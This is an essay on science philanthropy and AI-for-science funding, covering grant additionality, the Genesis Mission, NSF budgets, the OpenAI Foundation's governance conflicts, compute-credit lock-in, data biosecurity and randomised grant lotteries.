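Another of their examples comes closer to a real estimate. In 2009 the Gates Foundation, five governments and several international bodies promised to spend $1.5 billion on pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave companies a reason to make them. Chou and Brammer say this brought the vaccines forward by five years and saved about 700,000 lives by 2020, or roughly $2,100 of the promised money per life. The five-year figure is a judgement about what companies would have done otherwise. If the true figure were one year, each life saved would have cost several times as much.

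A foundation could roughly estimate the additionality of its own grants by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose Google.org checked on 17 runners-up from its latest call after two years and found that eight had carried out much the same project with other money. Since the winners were stronger applicants, at least about half of them could probably have done so too, which would put additionality at around 50% or lower.

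Philanthropy probably adds least where rich organisations are already racing each other. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a rival team announced a stronger result two months later.

### Companies and the Genesis Mission

Companies have much more to spend on AI for science than most foundations do. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the US government's Genesis Mission, nearly 70 times what Google.org gave in its latest round. The contribution probably costs the companies less than $2.4 billion, since running a model costs less than customers pay to use it. But a donor who buys scientists the same kind of computing is adding to what companies are already keen to give away.

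The government's contribution is even larger. In July 2026 the White House promised more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission from over 15 federal agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, four of them about health. Others concern the electricity grid, microchips, space data and the design of nuclear weapon components. By October the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

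Several of the challenges overlap with donors' plans. One is to use genes and proteins to predict how whole living systems behave, which is close to Biohub's goal for its cell models. Another is to find new uses for existing drugs, as the OpenAI Foundation's Alzheimer's programme is trying to do. Donors could pay for work that the government would have funded, although some of the overlap is deliberate, since the Department of Energy is helping to pay for Biohub's data.

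It is also unclear how much of the $5 billion is new. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

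A new programme can grow at the expense of old ones, as a recent example at the NSF shows. In 2022 Congress authorised $20 billion over five years for a new NSF directorate for technology and innovation, on top of $61 billion for the agency's other work, but it never provided most of the money. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the NSF's research budget was about $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026, while the new directorate's funding rose by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates lost $860 million, with biology down 27% and the social sciences down 40%. The new directorate's gain accounts for only a third of that loss, and most of the rest went to other parts of the agency.

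Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget and has until 11 December to decide. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that the Senate's draft bills would modestly increase funding for the NSF and NASA's science programmes, while House appropriators backed cuts of 20% and 17% respectively.

### Should donors fill the gap in ordinary science?

If companies and the government are both moving money into AI, a gift to the rest of science may achieve more. A biologist whose federal grant stops halfway through a five-year study may have no other source of money, and the first half of the work could go to waste. If a philanthropist rescued the study, nearly all of the work the gift funded might not have happened otherwise. Lawmakers questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up.

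France Córdova, a former NSF director who now leads an advisory group for science donors, says federal cuts would leave a gap far too big for donors to fill. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, she compares the $30.5 billion in cuts that the administration proposed for four major science agencies in 2026 with the $16.7 billion that donors gave to science in 2022. Even if donors redirected all of that giving, they could replace only about 55% of the lost funding. A 20% cut to the NSF's research budget alone would be about $1.4 billion a year, more than Biohub spends.

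Donors also risk committing money to replace federal funding that is never cut. Congress kept the NSF's research budget the same in 2026 as in 2024 instead of making the deep cut the administration wanted. A foundation that had promised in 2025 to cover the loss would have tied up its money unnecessarily or given Congress an excuse to make the cut.

Córdova would rather see donors support young scientists, riskier research and the preservation of data. Four foundations, including Sloan, already run a fund that helps researchers finish work interrupted by federal decisions. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation pays organisations to archive public-health and environmental datasets, some of which federal agencies have quietly restricted or removed.

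This kind of preservation is also useful for AI. A health survey that has followed the same people for 30 years would take 30 years to replace, however good the models become, and saving it costs far less than collecting a new one. But someone still has to keep the records up to date, because a survey that is no longer updated soon becomes of little use for studying the present.

Funding AI and funding ordinary science therefore partly overlap, since a grant for tumour measurements or protein structures helps laboratories whether or not they use AI. The case for funding general science instead is strongest when the alternative is donating computing and subscriptions, which companies already provide, and weakest when the alternative is shared data and risky experiments, which neither companies nor the government reliably fund.

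### Donors with a stake in AI

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, whose technology it hopes will transform medicine. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will also receive significantly more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation therefore gains financially if laboratories, hospitals and drug companies become OpenAI customers.

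The foundation and the company also share directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the company, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. OpenAI had promised California's attorney general that it would appoint a second director who was not on the company's board, and Christiano joined a few weeks before the deadline.

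The overlap matters most when the interests of the charity and the company diverge. If the foundation wanted to sell $20 billion of shares to pay for drug trials, the sale might push down the share price, and nine of the directors deciding this would also have a duty to the company. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that some of the foundation's critics want it to diversify its investments for a similar reason. They contrast it with the foundations California created in the 1990s, which had separate boards and received the charitable wealth of nonprofit health insurers that became companies. They also point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies but, they say, has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

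The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's company and can remove them at any time, so it legally controls the business. The foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently. OpenAI says that sharing directors keeps its mission and its commercial success moving together and avoids "fragmented governance". The attorneys general of California and Delaware raised concerns about conflicts of interest before approving the arrangement with conditions.

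The foundation's science grants so far show little sign of favouring OpenAI. Google or Anthropic can train models on an open dataset as easily as OpenAI can, and files on abandoned drugs are useful to everyone. Through its community programme, the foundation gave $450,000 to a member of the coalition campaigning against its structure, and placed no unusual limits on the group's advocacy. However, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several of its nonprofit critics during a lawsuit with Elon Musk, which some of them saw as intimidation.

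The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is more likely to show in what it doesn't fund. Because it owns OpenAI shares, it has little financial reason to pay for a rigorous trial that might find that AI barely speeds up laboratories, or that a competitor's system works better. Other donors could pay for those trials, and the foundation could give money to an independent body that chooses which trials to fund.

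Company credits could tie researchers to one company's product, because students who learn research with it may keep using it when they run their own laboratories. Anthropic says its partnerships with the Allen Institute, a bioscience research centre, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute "position Claude at the center of scientific experimentation". At the Australian National University, researchers receive free Claude credits and the computing school is building Claude into new courses.

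A laboratory can benefit from a seller's free tools without becoming dependent on that seller. Switching is easy if a scientist only uses Claude to summarise papers, because other chatbots can do the same, but much harder if years of automated experiments depend on software written around one model. Foundations could reduce the problem by giving credits that scientists can spend with any supplier and by asking grantees to test their software on at least two models.

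### Who chooses the questions?

Even a donor with no shares in AI companies chooses which diseases and ideas to fund. *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?* (2026), an essay from CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, distinguishes gifts that strengthen public institutions, gifts that fill a temporary gap, and gifts that replace public decisions with private ones. Its author saw private decisions replace public ones in Bangladesh, where charities that had stepped in for a weak state gradually took over public work without answering to the public. The essay warns that recipients can come to depend permanently on help that was meant to be temporary.

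Its best comparison is between Covid vaccines and carbon removal. The US government paid private firms to make vaccines, but the government itself defined the emergency and the purpose. In carbon removal, philanthropists, technology companies and private buyers created a market and set its standards before the public had discussed how much of the technology it wanted. Biohub's plan to model every human cell could raise the same objection, since the couple who fund it picked the goal.

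Curing disease is much less controversial than choosing a climate policy, and few voters would oppose research on Alzheimer's. The objection has more force when donors decide which diseases come first. In Taylor's March update, the OpenAI Foundation said one of its priorities is diseases that kill or disable many people but attract little funding. A published ranking of diseases by deaths, existing spending and chances of progress would let outsiders challenge that choice.

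Public funding isn't perfectly accountable either. A proposed rule would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected, while Kratsios says the change is necessary because fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas. Several private funders with different tastes could protect scientists whose subjects fall out of political favour, but not if they are a handful of technology billionaires who like the same ideas.

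Private funders can also leave abruptly. Arena BioWorks, a for-profit research institute with $500 million from wealthy backers, closed in November 2025 after less than two years (Grove, 2026, *Will billionaire tech donors move fast and fix things in research?*). Oracle founder Larry Ellison withdrew a $115 million pledge to Harvard in 2005 and is now spending a reported £10 billion on an institute in Oxford.

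The new institutes also compete for the same scientists. FutureHouse, which developed Robin, pays junior researchers $125,000 a year, and a senior Oxford academic told Grove that Ellison's institute was "raiding" the university. If an institute hires a biologist who would have done similar work at Oxford, the gift adds only the difference between what the biologist achieves in the two places. Santa Ono, the president of Ellison's institute, replies that it keeps scientists in Britain who might otherwise leave for the United States. That would benefit Britain, but not necessarily science as a whole. Ono calls the institute a strategic investment rather than philanthropy.

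The CSPO essay proposes that donors publish who chose their priorities, who advised them and who stands to benefit, and that they ask the public which problems to work on before starting a programme. Consultation would slow donors down a little, but a delay of a few months matters much less for a ten-year programme than for an emergency grant.

### Duplicated pilots and dangerous data

Chou and Brammer complain that, without coordination, every foundation tends to "chase its own shiny pilot program" instead of building shared infrastructure. Ten foundations could easily fund small trials of ten similar chatbots for reading papers, with none getting enough money to become a reliable tool.

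Some duplication is useful. If two teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem and their approaches are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. If both use the same language model on the same data, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the second grant adds very little to that chance. Donors should therefore check whether two projects could fail for the same reason, which they can't tell from similar titles.

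Chou and Brammer recommend shared funding, payments tied to agreed milestones, and a public list of projects that donors have already tested. Biohub and Wellcome already share a fund for scientific software. Chou and Brammer work for Google DeepMind, which benefits when donors pay for open data and take on early risk, but their advice would help other companies just as much.

Sharing data openly also carries a risk, because data that help scientists design vaccines may help someone design a more dangerous virus, and nobody can take a dataset back once it is online. OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for handling certain infectious-disease data as carefully as sensitive health records. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of data, called "dual-use"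 because it is useful for both medicine and weapons.

Most datasets that donors are funding contain no such information. Measurements of how the immune system recognises a tumour would do little to help a terrorist, so strict rules for a small class of virus data would barely hinder cancer research. Chemistry is less clear-cut, because a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help a chemist avoid them or find them.

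Some funders have safeguards. Researchers who apply for Anthropic's credits must pass a biosecurity review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. The OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme to better detect and prevent biological threats. Reviewing applicants works for credits, which a company can cut off, but it can't stop people who never apply from misusing open data. The decision about what to publish has to come before the data exist, ideally as a condition of the grant.

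### How funders could learn whether their money works

A lottery that tested whether AI leads to more discoveries would also measure additionality, because the applicants who lose show what happens without the gift. Suppose a company has 500 applicants for 200 large awards of computing. It could fund the 30 strongest, reject the 130 weakest, and draw lots among the remaining 340 for the other 170 places. If 60% of the winners finish their projects within two years and 45% of the losers do so anyway, then

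additionality = (60 − 45) ÷ 60 = 25%.

A difference of that size would be just detectable with 170 applicants in each group. The result would also apply to middle-ranked applicants, who are mostly the ones a donor would add by expanding a programme. The draw would not be unfair to the strongest applicants, because they would get awards anyway.

No funder appears to allot AI credits this way yet. Anthropic picks researchers by its own criteria. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it would start inviting applications on single themes, starting with rare diseases, because it believes its grantees do better when they work on related questions and share tips. It could easily test this by randomly assigning some winners to a themed group and leaving others on their own.

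The OpenAI Foundation is already paying for OpenADMET's blind prediction contests. A contest usually shows which model is best, but with a small change it could also show how much a dataset improved the predictions. The organisers could train the same model with and without the new data and score both versions on the same secret molecules. If the scores hardly differ, the next grant should pay for a different kind of measurement.

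Most funders still measure activity rather than results. The Department of Energy reports the number of projects in the Genesis Mission, and the White House says the mission aims to double America's research output but doesn't define output. The OpenAI Foundation is more specific. It says that only tests in cells, tissues and animals can show whether its AI-designed Alzheimer's molecules succeed more often than conventional ones. For a fair comparison, the laboratories would need to run both kinds through the same experiments and publish both success rates.

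The foundation has also set a target it can measure in patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* describes a programme to at least double the rate at which people with hepatitis C are cured in eight states within two years. The programme delivers existing treatments, so its results are easier to measure than those of research, which may not reach patients for ten years. The foundation will still need to compare those states with others, because cure rates might rise everywhere.

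Research grants need earlier measures of success that are harder to inflate than paper counts. For drug projects, these could include the share of predictions that another laboratory confirms, the number of new datasets that other teams use, and the share of drug candidates that pass phase 2. Issues in Science and Technology reports that universities disclose too little about who funds their research for anyone to judge the effect of each source. Foundations could partly fix this by publishing the purpose, result and any other funders of every grant.

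The OpenAI Foundation is in the best position to start because it is still building its grant-making system and is hiring more than 20 people, including a head of grant operations. Its application forms could ask from the beginning for permission to contact rejected applicants two years later. Adding that question now would cost almost nothing, whereas tracing thousands of past applicants would be slow and expensive.
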